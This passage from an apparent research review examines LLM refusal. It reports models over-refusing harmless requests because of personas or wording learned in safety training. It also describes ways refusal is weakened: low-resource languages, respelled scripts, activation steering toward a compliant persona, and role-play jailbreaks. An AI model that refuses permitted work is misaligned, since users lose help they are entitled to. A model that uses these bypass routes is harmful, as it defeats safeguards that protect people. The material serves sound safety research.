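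The other test was multiple choice. The model saw a respelled request and four similar requests in the usual script, and had to pick the one with the same meaning. Bin Safi read the probabilities of the four answer letters rather than having the model write a reply, and put the correct option in each position in turn because small models often favour a particular letter. Single-letter answers tend to suppress refusal, which is an advantage here.

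Some models failed a control in which one option was an exact copy of the text, so Bin Safi excluded those results, leaving 12 combinations of model and spelling. The models chose the correct meaning 42.0% to 97.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In all 12 combinations, they identified the meaning 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points more often than they either refused or addressed the request in an ordinary reply.

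A model could do well by matching the sounds of Arabizi to Arabic letters without understanding the words. To check this, Bin Safi gave five models the options in English instead. Accuracy fell to between 47.0% and 75.5%, so matching sounds may have helped, but the models still did much better than chance.

The models didn't answer many more of the harmful requests in the new spelling, as they should have if they could interpret it but had learned to refuse only in the usual one. The results therefore don't fit the idea that safety is tied to the script. They also don't fit the idea that the models can't read the spelling, because Qwen3-4B identified the meaning of 78.5% of the Arabizi requests but refused only about 5% of them, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

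Bin Safi argues that a model can work out a request's meaning when the task requires it, but often doesn't when it simply replies. Refusal usually became more common when models decoded the request before answering, which supports this explanation. But being able to identify a request's meaning was a poor predictor of refusal. The models refused 18% of the requests they identified in the multiple-choice test and 8% of the others.

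Bin Safi also examined the respelled requests that models refused. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the Arabic refusal direction turned all 17 tested Arabizi refusals into compliance, so the model seems to use the same signal in both scripts. Removing the English direction did this for only 29% of Leetspeak refusals, which Bin Safi takes as evidence that a different mechanism produces them. This inference is less convincing because, in a separate test at a neighbouring layer, removing the English direction reversed only 26% of refusals in ordinary English. A word-based measure did show a large difference, 93.5% in ordinary English against 25.5% in Leetspeak, so the conclusion depends on how one counts a reversed refusal.

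### Calibration, comprehension and coverage

Researchers disagree about why refusal weakens in other languages. Aziz and colleagues argue that models still detect the harm but the signal is too weak to make them refuse. They computed a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages and applied it to the others. It separated the two kinds of prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower on this direction in low-resource languages, so they were less likely to reach the level at which the models usually refused. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it.

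Poor calibration doesn't explain every failure. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier to detect harmful prompts, adjusted its threshold with a few examples from each language, and strengthened the harm signal whenever the classifier detected harm. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier had missed most of the harmful requests that the model still didn't refuse. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier had detected about two-thirds of the harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, so strengthening the signal wasn't enough to make the model refuse them.

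The AUROC may also overstate how well the models detect harm. The harmful prompts came from test sets such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so the two groups differ in topic and wording as well as harm. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) studied two of the same models using harmless prompts with the same structure and length as the harmful ones, and found that separation fell close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the later layers. The two studies also used different classifiers, so the choice of prompts may not fully explain the disagreement.

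Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour in Yoruba is another reason for doubt. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether the request was harmful.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, think that some models don't understand the requests at all. In their tests, PALO, a model built on Llama-2-7B that reads images and text, gave unsafe replies to up to 33% of harmful text requests in high-resource languages, but only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu. It rarely refused in Bengali or Urdu either. Instead, it often repeated itself or described things that weren't in the image. Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data throughout training, showed the opposite pattern, giving unsafe replies to 3% of requests in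 English and 16% in Bengali.

Choi and colleagues found similar confusion in some of the 27 country-specific models they tested. Models with a lower ASR tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly a result of the scoring, since a reply can't count as both irrelevant and a successful attack. But two of the models with the lowest ASR also scored close to chance on a general knowledge test, so they probably had trouble understanding the requests. The ten large models rarely gave irrelevant replies, so confusion can't explain their high ASRs.

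A confused reply can make a model look safe or unsafe, depending on what a study measures. Malik and colleagues looked for harmful content, so they counted confused replies as safe, while Wang and colleagues and Ivanova looked for refusals, so they counted such replies as compliance. Ifebi and colleagues excluded incoherent replies, but their filter checked only language, characters and length, so a fluent but off-topic reply would pass.

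Bin Safi rejects misunderstanding as the explanation for the off-topic replies, because the models could recover the meaning when asked. That conclusion may not apply to PALO, because Bin Safi's models handled the same requests well in their usual spelling, whereas PALO may not know much Urdu.

Wei and colleagues' explanation, that safety training covers less than pretraining, fits Qwen3-VL best because the model seems to understand Bengali but gives more unsafe replies in it than in English. The explanation is also compatible with poor calibration, since limited safety training in a language could leave the harm signal weak. It accounts less well for the off-topic replies to respelled requests, because teaching a model to refuse more Arabizi requests wouldn't directly teach it to decode them.

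Coverage may matter more for models that read the new spelling well. Gemma-3-27B, the largest model Bin Safi tested, refused 74% of the Arabizi requests, the highest rate of any model. But it also gave specific harmful content in 4.0% of its Arabizi replies, again the highest rate. Stronger models might therefore go off topic less often, and instead refuse or give harmful answers more often.

### Problems with translated tests

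Most of these studies used machine translation, which can change a request's meaning as well as its language. To test the effect, Ifebi and colleagues translated requests into another language, back into English, and into that language again. This raised the attack success rate over a single translation from 14% to 51% for Korean in Aya-Expanse-8B and from 15% to 48% for Hindi in Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that the new phrasing made the harm harder to detect. But the extra translations could also have made the requests milder or less clear, and their judge counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success.

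Their results for converted scripts are also hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR for requests in Scottish Gaelic was 90% after ordinary translation and 0% after conversion to Latin letters. Scottish Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should have changed very little. The difference may come from the conversion procedure rather than how the model handles scripts.

Checking translations is hardest in the languages where the gap seems largest. Ivanova reviewed the Bashkir, Belarusian and Tajik prompts using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native proficiency in any of the three, and was least confident about Bashkir. Bin Safi had native speakers check the Arabic and Hindi prompts, and an audit still found errors to fix before the final runs. Ten Hindi prompts contained refusal text, probably because the translation model had declined to translate some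 requests.

The judge that labels refusals also has to understand the language. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models refused few unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages it tested, and more when the prompts were translated into English. But its own refusal detector found more refusals in the African languages than a standard one did, perhaps because its detector could process longer replies. For *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, one author, a native Somali speaker, checked a sample of the judge's labels.

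Even a perfect translation of an English test would leave out harms specific to other countries. Choi and colleagues give the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit on a home. A model could refuse every request in a Korean translation of AdvBench and still help someone steal a tenant's deposit.

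## How does a persona change what a model refuses?

Giving a model a persona can raise or lower its refusal rate. The same persona can be safe when a prompt describes it but dangerous when researchers produce it by steering the model's activations.

A persona is the role a model adopts. Developers and users can assign one in the prompt, for example by telling the model it is a skeptical colleague. Steering the model's activations can also produce one without a written instruction. Chat models have a default persona, the helpful assistant that developers train them to play. A user who says "I'm a nurse" is giving their own identity, not assigning the model a persona.

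### Demographic personas and false refusals

*No for Some, Yes for Others* compared personas with other causes of false refusal. It gave 16 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 32 billion parameters three harmless tasks: judging how offensive a text was, judging how polite it was, and deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Each prompt asked how a particular persona, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would label the text. The researchers used 15 personas and nine versions of the instructions, and sampled combinations at random.

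On average, the models refused 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 1.4% of the logic prompts. Refusal rates differed far more between models than between these types of prompt. Llama-2-13B refused 87.4% of the offensiveness prompts and Llama-3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Personas also affected refusal in some models. For example, Gemma-2-9B refused 13.2% of these prompts with a persona and almost none without one.

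To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, in which each factor adds to the log-odds of a refusal:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refusal})}{1-P(\text{refusal})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{persona}} + \beta_{\text{prompt}}$$

The offensiveness task had a coefficient of 4.16 relative to the logic task, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 64. The coefficients for the personas "a Black person" (2.62) and "a man" (0.06) imply that the odds of refusal are about 13 times higher for "a Black person". Paraphrasing the prompt had a comparatively weak effect. The factors ranked in the same order (model, task, persona, prompt) on a second measure, which is based on how much the refusal rate shifts when one factor is known.

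The nine versions of the prompt combined three phrasings with three answer formats. Format strongly affected refusal in some models, despite the low ranking. Gemma-2-9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness prompts that let it answer freely. Those prompts made up about a third of the total, so they must account for nearly all of its refusals. The average effect is smaller because it includes models and tasks with hardly any refusals.

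These refusals also may not all have been mistakes. A model that declines to say how "a Black person" would rate a text may be avoiding the assumption that the whole group shares one opinion. Prejudice against minorities doesn't easily explain why "a White person" had the second-highest refusal rate. Because the prompts never told the model to be any of these people, the results provide little evidence about role play.

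### Personas that reduce refusal

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) assigned personas to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and refusals fell. The task came from a classic psychology experiment in which people divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. One persona was warm and cooperative, and the other was skeptical and comfortable disagreeing. The table gives the percentage of replies that were refusals, out of 160 in each cell.

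| Version of the task | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook groups, study not named | 14.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Textbook groups, study named | 23.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Invented groups, study not named | 19.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Invented groups, study named | 10.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Personas with opposite temperaments had almost the same effect, so temperament probably wasn't responsible. Perhaps any character makes the model treat the task as an exercise. Giving the model only a name would test this, but Bose did not include that condition. The result also comes from only one model and one harmless task.

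Other personas have different effects. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that most assigned personas lowered refusal in Qwen and Ernie, while DeepSeek refused more with some personas and less with others. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), which tested Qwen2.5-7B among other models, found that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals on a set of jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. That persona's role is to guard against unsafe requests, so it is hardly a change of style.

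### Rank

A persona can also give the model a higher or lower rank than the requester. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) simulated conversations between pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, in which one asked for something the other should refuse. All six models complied more often when the requester had the higher rank, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5's compliance rose from 5.2% to 7.4%.

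Swapping the roles changes both who asks and who answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model playing a teacher defers to the principal or a model playing a principal is stricter. The researchers also conclude that the effect shrinks in larger models, but their evidence is inconsistent. Their main results give gaps of 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1 for the 70B version, while a separate comparison by size gives 2.0 and 1.1. Instructing GPT-5 not to show the effect cut its compliance to 0.3% or less, whichever role made the request.

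### What users reveal about themselves

In 2024, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* reported that GPT-3.5's refusal rate varied with the user's stated age, gender, ethnicity and favourite American football team. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías tested whether stating an identity affects refusals differently from writing in a dialect. They had Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B write one-sentence continuations of Wikipedia text about gender, race, religion and politics. Refusals became more common when the user said "I'm Black", but fell to near zero when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English.

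Haq and Saldías call this drop in refusals a "dialect jailbreak", but continuing a sentence from Wikipedia is harmless, so most of the lost refusals were probably false ones. The dialect prompts also drew more negative content on sensitive topics, which is a real drawback. The comparison depends on a single sentence for each dialect. Both sentences ask for help, unlike the standard English control, so friendliness could explain some of the difference.

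### Steering towards compliance

When a prompt sets the persona, the model may respond to what the prompt's wording implies about the request. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, instead steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a "compliant" persona by adding a direction to their activations at layer 20 while the models answered the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. They found this direction by giving each model system prompts that told it to answer fully and others that told it to be evasive, then taking the difference between the average activations.

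They sort non-refusals into two categories. A "bypass" is a reply with no stock refusal phrase that at least one of two judges rated harmful. "Degenerate" covers all other non-refusals, typically incoherent or off-topic text. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Intervention | Llama: refused | Llama: bypass | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 69.0 |
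| Add persona at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 31.9 |
| Add persona, remove it at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 67.1 |
| Add persona, remove it at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 75.7 |
| Add persona, remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| Add persona, add refusal at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Add persona, add refusal at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 | 69.6 |

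Steering almost eliminated refusal in Llama, though more than half of the replies were degenerate rather than harmful. Removing the persona component restored refusal, while removing a random direction had no effect.

Zhong and Li conclude that persona controls refusal "at the late-layer expression stage". In their account, a model detects harm in its early layers, builds a refusal signal in the middle ones, and turns that signal into words in the late ones. The compliant persona leaves the signal intact but stops it from producing a refusal. This would explain why strengthening the signal at layer 14 failed to restore refusals, while strengthening it at layer 22 partly worked. An earlier study of user personas, *Who's asking?* (2024), also placed a model's safeguards in its later layers.

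However, the experiment's design determined much of this answer. Zhong and Li added the persona at layer 20, so it could not have affected anything the model computed before that layer. Removing it at the same layer largely undoes the addition, which makes the 96.8% less impressive than it looks. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, and the resulting 85.9% is also the right figure to compare with the random control.

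The result at layer 14 is also odd. One judge rated 98.1% of Llama's replies unsafe, but the replies averaged only 0.01 on a scale of harmful information from 0 to 3. They were neither refusals nor useful to an attacker, so they are weak evidence about where refusal fails. Zhong and Li also never steered with a random direction of the same strength, so some of the lost refusals could come from disrupting the model in general.

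### Is compliance just the opposite of refusal?

Zhong and Li found that the cosine similarity between the compliant persona direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. It would be near −1 if the persona were simply refusal reversed, so they argue that the persona can't work by directly cancelling the refusal signal.

A small cosine doesn't rule that out, because the size of the push matters too. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the persona direction $v$ changes the projection onto the refusal direction $\hat r$ as follows:

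$$\hat r^{\top}(h+\alpha v) = \hat r^{\top}h + \alpha\,\lVert v\rVert\,\cos(v,\hat r)$$

A cosine of −0.18 means the projection falls by 18% of the length of the push, which could be a lot if the push is large. Steering with $v$ after removing its component along $\hat r$ would show whether cancellation is responsible.

The choice of trait is a bigger problem. One instruction for the evasive side was "Always deflect, redirect, or refuse", and one for the compliant side ruled out refusals. The persona direction therefore partly contrasts refusing with answering, so adding it should be expected to reduce refusal. This weakens the claim that persona and refusal are two separate mechanisms. A persona whose description had nothing to do with refusing would be a fairer test.

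*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested personas built from personality traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. The researchers gave four models the same personas through prompts and through steering, and measured the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier, Llama Guard 3, rated unsafe.

| Model | Prompted persona (%) | Steered persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
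| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9 | 3.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B was much more vulnerable to steering than to prompting, while the other three models were more vulnerable to prompting. Zhong and Li's most dramatic result also comes from Llama-3.1-8B, so it may not generalize well to other models. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 31.9% of the requests after steering.

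A model steered toward a persona may not behave as the persona's description suggests. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 3.8% of requests when prompted with a conscientious and agreeable persona and 81.8% when steered toward it, even after Li and colleagues matched how strongly the two methods expressed the persona on harmless prompts. They found that the conscientiousness direction in this model points away from refusal. A prompt that describes a careful, cooperative person encourages careful behavior. Adding the corresponding direction also changes the activations in other ways, including moving them away from refusal.

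Llama Guard 3 also rated nearly all of Zhong and Li's odd layer 14 replies unsafe, which is a reason for some caution about the steered figures. But Li and colleagues report that the conscientious persona's unsafe replies were coherent and on topic.

### The assistant axis

Few users can steer a model's activations, but an ordinary conversation can also move a model away from its default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. The assistant axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles:

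$$a_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_\ell^{\,(r)}$$

Here $R$ is the number of roles that the model fully adopted and $\ell$ is the layer. The farther an activation lies along the axis, the more the model resembles its usual self. The consultant and reviewer roles are near the assistant end, and the bard and ghost roles are at the other end.

The axis is distinct from the refusal direction. They were nearly at right angles in Zhong and Li's two smaller models, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant during jailbreaks that assign a harmful role, harmful answers became much rarer, but refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. Most often, the model still engaged with the question but redirected its answer to something harmless.

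### Drifting out of character

Lu and colleagues studied drift by simulating conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though these involved no jailbreak attempts.

The user's latest message mattered most, although "drift" suggests a slow slide. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a corrupt information broker and answered unethical questions. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations moved it back towards the assistant persona, it refused the next harmful question in half of the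 attempts.

Lu and colleagues also assigned the model a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The farther the role had moved the model from the assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Preventing activations from falling below a normal level on the axis cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, which is evidence that position on the axis is partly a cause. Leaving the default character allows a harmful one to replace it, but whether the model becomes harmful depends on the new role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

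Coding may not keep models in character as reliably as these short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted a real coding session of more than a thousand turns with personal questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. In 17 of 23 models, the answers were clearly less assistant-like than after filler text of the same length. The change often appeared early in the session and did not build up steadily. However, Ding and colleagues scored tone, such as whether a model named a favourite language instead of disclaiming preferences, and a change in tone does not necessarily mean that a model has become more willing to help with something harmful.

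Fiction may move a model in the same direction as role play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that internal features active during storytelling also pushed a model away from the assistant and towards a role-play persona. The paper used a direction like the assistant axis only for measurement, without assuming that a single direction defines the assistant.

The axis also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed it for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate runs in English. In languages with less text on the web, the model's default state lay closer to the role-playing end of the English axis.

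Models refuse less in low-resource languages such as Swahili. This might be partly because they are already somewhat out of character in those languages, but the evidence for this is thin. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis. When Yoo and colleagues assigned roles, Qwen3-32B fully adopted them in 38% of replies in low-resource languages and 82% in high-resource ones. If the model were closer to role-playing by default in low-resource languages, we would expect the opposite.

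## How does safety training tie refusal to particular words?

Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and a model can learn to link refusal with wording that recurs in either. Small open models refused innocent requests that contained harmless phrases from harmful training requests. The stock sentence that opens most training refusals also made false refusals more common. When Kim and Kim removed that sentence from 256 training examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 39%, and still answered only 2% of AdvBench's harmful ones.

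### Words in the request

Most of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. A request for a fake testimonial video, for example, might include the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such harmless wording a refusal trigger once a model has learned to link it with refusal.

GPT-4o extracted the triggers by listing the harmless events in each harmful training request, then writing a new request that kept those events and left out the harm. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new request, the extraction was repeated. A request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". The extracted triggers are therefore whole requests that stay close to harmful ones, and GPT-4o sometimes added reassuring words as well as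 removing alarming ones.

GPT-4o also reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 was a paraphrase, level 2 could drop one object or action, and level 3 could drop any number of them. If models learn triggers, refusals should become rarer as the wording moves away from the training request. The researchers fine-tuned two models with a loss that weighs refusals against ordinary answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} l(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j} l(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

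Here $x_h$ is a harmful request with refusal $y_r$, $x_b$ is a harmless request with answer $y_a$, and $l$ measures how badly the model predicts the reply. With $\alpha = 1$, the model trains only on refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused. "Llama 3" is a public 8B variant that refuses very little, and "Llama 2" is the 7B chat model.

| Request | Llama 3: before | Llama 3: $\alpha = 1$ | Llama 3: $\alpha = 0.2$ | Llama 2: before | Llama 2: $\alpha = 1$ | Llama 2: $\alpha = 0.2$ |
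|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

The results for $\alpha = 0.2$ are more informative than those for $\alpha = 1$, which are weak evidence because a model that trains only on refusals may refuse almost anything. At $\alpha = 0.2$, Llama 3 refused the loosest rewordings 26 percentage points less often than the triggers, and Llama 2 refused them 35 points less often. Part of the gap in Llama 2 existed before this training, when it already refused the triggers more often than the rewordings. But training also raised refusals of the triggers more than refusals of the loosest rewordings, by 68 points compared with 43 in Llama 3 and by 45 compared with 29 in Llama 2.

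Triggers can't fully explain the refusals, since Llama 3 still refused 45% of requests that had lost much of their original content. In another test, with a general set of instructions as the harmless training data, it refused 96% of the maths word problems in GSM8K, a standard test set, even though they share very little wording with harmful requests. The model had apparently learned, in part, to refuse regardless of the wording.

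Xue and colleagues also looked for triggers inside the model. They scored how similar a harmless test request $q$ is to a trigger $t$ by averaging the cosine similarity of their activations at the last token, over the set $S$ of layers from the 15th onward:

$$s(q,t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S} \cos\big(h_\ell(q), h_\ell(t)\big)$$

Koala is a collection of ordinary user requests. The Koala requests that Llama 2 wrongly refused were closer to their 5 to 20 most similar triggers than the requests it answered were to theirs.

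This fits the idea that refusal spreads from triggers to similar requests, but the measurement is partly circular. The researchers used the version of Llama 2 that had trained only on refusals, and it refused 95% of the triggers. By the last token of a prompt, a model's activations already reflect whether it is about to refuse, so two requests may look alike only because the model will refuse both. Measuring the similarity before the safety training would avoid this problem. The rewording test is therefore better evidence for triggers than the activations are, although it is also limited because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

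### Words in the refusal

Kim and Kim kept the harmful requests the same and changed the replies. They took 256 safety examples from Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a public dataset in which 1,922 of 2,163 replies give a refusal statement and then a rationale. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite the replies in several versions, including the statement alone, the rationale alone, and both. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned four models on the mixtures, starting from the base versions so that earlier safety training couldn't influence the results.

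The table gives the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered after each kind of training.

| Replies to harmful training requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 49 | 44 | 37 |
| Statement alone | 48 | 56 | 50 | 31 |
| Rationale alone | 71 | 75 | 68 | 65 |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 58 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
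| Rationale, then statement | 60 | 60 | 54 | 61 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44 | 55 | 51 | 54 |
| One of 15 statements, then rationale | 55 | 63 | 44 | 43 |

Dropping the statement raised compliance with safe prompts by 24 to 32 points, and by 18 to 22 points on OKTest, another set of harmless requests with alarming words. A model that has learned only rationales might lecture the user instead of apologising, so Kim and Kim used a language model as a judge and instructed it to count lectures and partial answers as refusals. The judge's labels agreed well with those of human annotators (kappa of 0.81).

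Safety declined only slightly with rationales alone. Llama answered 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests, the same as with both parts. On MaliciousInstruct, Llama's rate rose from 2% to 6% and Mistral's from 0% to 6%. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies instead, Llama's rate there rose from 0% to 2% and Mistral's did not rise. On four collections of jailbreak-style requests, Llama averaged 20% harmful compliance with rationales alone and 21% with both parts.

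Adding a rationale to a refusal did not help when the stock refusal statement came first. In three of the four models, training on the statement and rationale together led to more false refusals on XSTest than training on the statement alone. The benefit of rationales therefore seems to come from making the model write one without the stock statement first.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the small size of these models and training runs. Removing the statement raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 50% to 75% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 42% to 79% in Qwen2.5-72B. The same kind of reply worked best with up to 2,048 safety examples. The effect also appeared without training, when Kim and Kim put a few example exchanges in a base model's prompt. Llama-3.1-8B answered 81% of the safe prompts when the example refusals had only rationales, and 52% when they also had the statement.

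### Is it the apology or the repetition?

A refusal statement could cause false refusals because of what it means, because it comes first, or because it is always the same. The other rows of the table help separate these possibilities.

The statement's position matters a good deal. Moving it to the end closed 42% to 86% of the XSTest gap between training on both parts and training on the rationale alone. The words were nearly the same, so their meaning can't explain the improvement.

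The most surprising result came from the neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!" The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, but adding it to every rationale removed most of the benefit in three of the four models. When someone asked the resulting Llama model how to fix a crack in a pipe, its response included thanks, a warning that working with pipes could be dangerous, and a recommendation to call a plumber. The response from the model trained on rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty.

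A fixed opening probably makes refusal too easy to learn. If every reply to a harmful request starts with the same words, the first word determines whether the model refuses, and an alarming word in the request may be enough to predict it. Refusals that give a rationale start in many different ways, and to write one such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model has to use what the request was about. This explanation assumes that replies to ordinary instructions in the training mix did not share the fixed opening, since otherwise it would not have distinguished refusals from other replies.

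Varying the refusal statement reduced over-refusal in only some models, which suggests that repetition is not the only problem. Kim and Kim wrote 15 versions in different tones, such as "Regrettably, I cannot assist with this type of request". Compared with the fixed statement, these raised compliance with safe prompts by 16 points in Llama, 14 in Mistral and 6 in Qwen, but not at all in Gemma. Safety also suffered more than it did with rationales alone. Mistral's compliance with AdvBench prompts rose from 1% to 10%, and Gemma's from 1% to 6%. All 15 versions announce a refusal at the start of the reply, so a model could learn to treat them as one group.

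The content of the rationale also affects how often models refuse. Kim and Kim compared rationales that name the requested action with ones that refer only to "this kind of behavior". Llama answered 80% of the safe XSTest prompts after training on the specific rationales and 66% after training on the generic ones, and the other models showed gaps of 12 to 14 points. Models trained on the specific rationales also answered slightly more harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, Llama answered 5% instead of 2%.

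### Planting an association on purpose

Kim and Kim also tested whether a refusal statement could tie refusal to a word they chose. They did a separate training run for each of the words *drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*. In each run, they added the statement only to the roughly 51 replies whose requests contained the chosen word, and left the rest as rationales. They then gave the model 50 harmless requests for each of the five words.

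The table gives the percentage of these requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. The last column averages the four runs in which the statement was paired with a different word.

| Word in the request | No statements | Statement with this word | Statement with another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 70 | 83 |
| Kill | 82 | 76 | 82.5 |
| Money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Steal | 64 | 52 | 65.5 |
| Shoot | 88 | 72 | 88.5 |

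Some of these differences are only partly due to the particular word. Compliance with the requests about money fell to 42% even when the statement was paired with another word, so only 6 of the 24 percentage points lost, or three of the 50 requests used for each word, are specific to *money*.

The overall pattern is much stronger evidence than any single comparison. Four models and five words give 20 comparisons, and in all 20 the model answered the fewest requests, or tied for the fewest, when the stock sentence was paired with the word being tested. On average, it answered 11 points fewer than when the sentence was paired with another word. About 50 examples were enough to produce this effect, even though every harmful request got some kind of refusal in every run. The stock sentence therefore strengthens the link between an alarming word and refusal.

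A further test examined which words the models relied on. Kim and Kim blanked out one word of a request at a time and measured the change in the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply. They measured this uncertainty as entropy:

$$H_1 = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the reply starts with token $v$. The researchers then sorted the influential words by hand for 79 of the safe XSTest prompts. After training on both parts, Llama relied mainly on risky-sounding words in 48 prompts, on words with little meaning in 24, and on words that convey what the user wants in only 7. After training on rationales alone, it relied mainly on words that convey what the user wants in 78. Sorting by hand could introduce bias, but the difference is very large.

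Kim and Kim also point out that entropy was lower after training on both parts, averaging 0.25 on XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 0.84 after training on rationales alone. This adds little, because training on refusals that all start alike will make the start of a model's refusals more predictable.

### Why the first words change most

Starting a base model's reply with the first words of a refusal is nearly enough to make it behave safely. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama-2-7B model's replies with "I apologize", its rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 14.4%. Starting them with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%, and reduced the base Gemma-7B model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

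The base models presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing tend to go on refusing. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its goal by making a few opening words more likely, while barely changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. But the chat versions became far more likely to produce harmful content when their replies did not begin with a refusal.

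The training data contain whole refusals, however, so it isn't obvious why training should change mostly the first words. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give an explanation based on how predictable the later words are. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_{t+1}\mid x, r_{:t})$$

where $x$ is the harmful request, $r_{:t}$ is the refusal up to position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A token that the model already predicts well adds little to this loss, so training on it hardly changes the weights.

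Suppose that after some position $t_c$ the base model gives every next token of the refusal a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Lyu and colleagues prove that, at the start of training,

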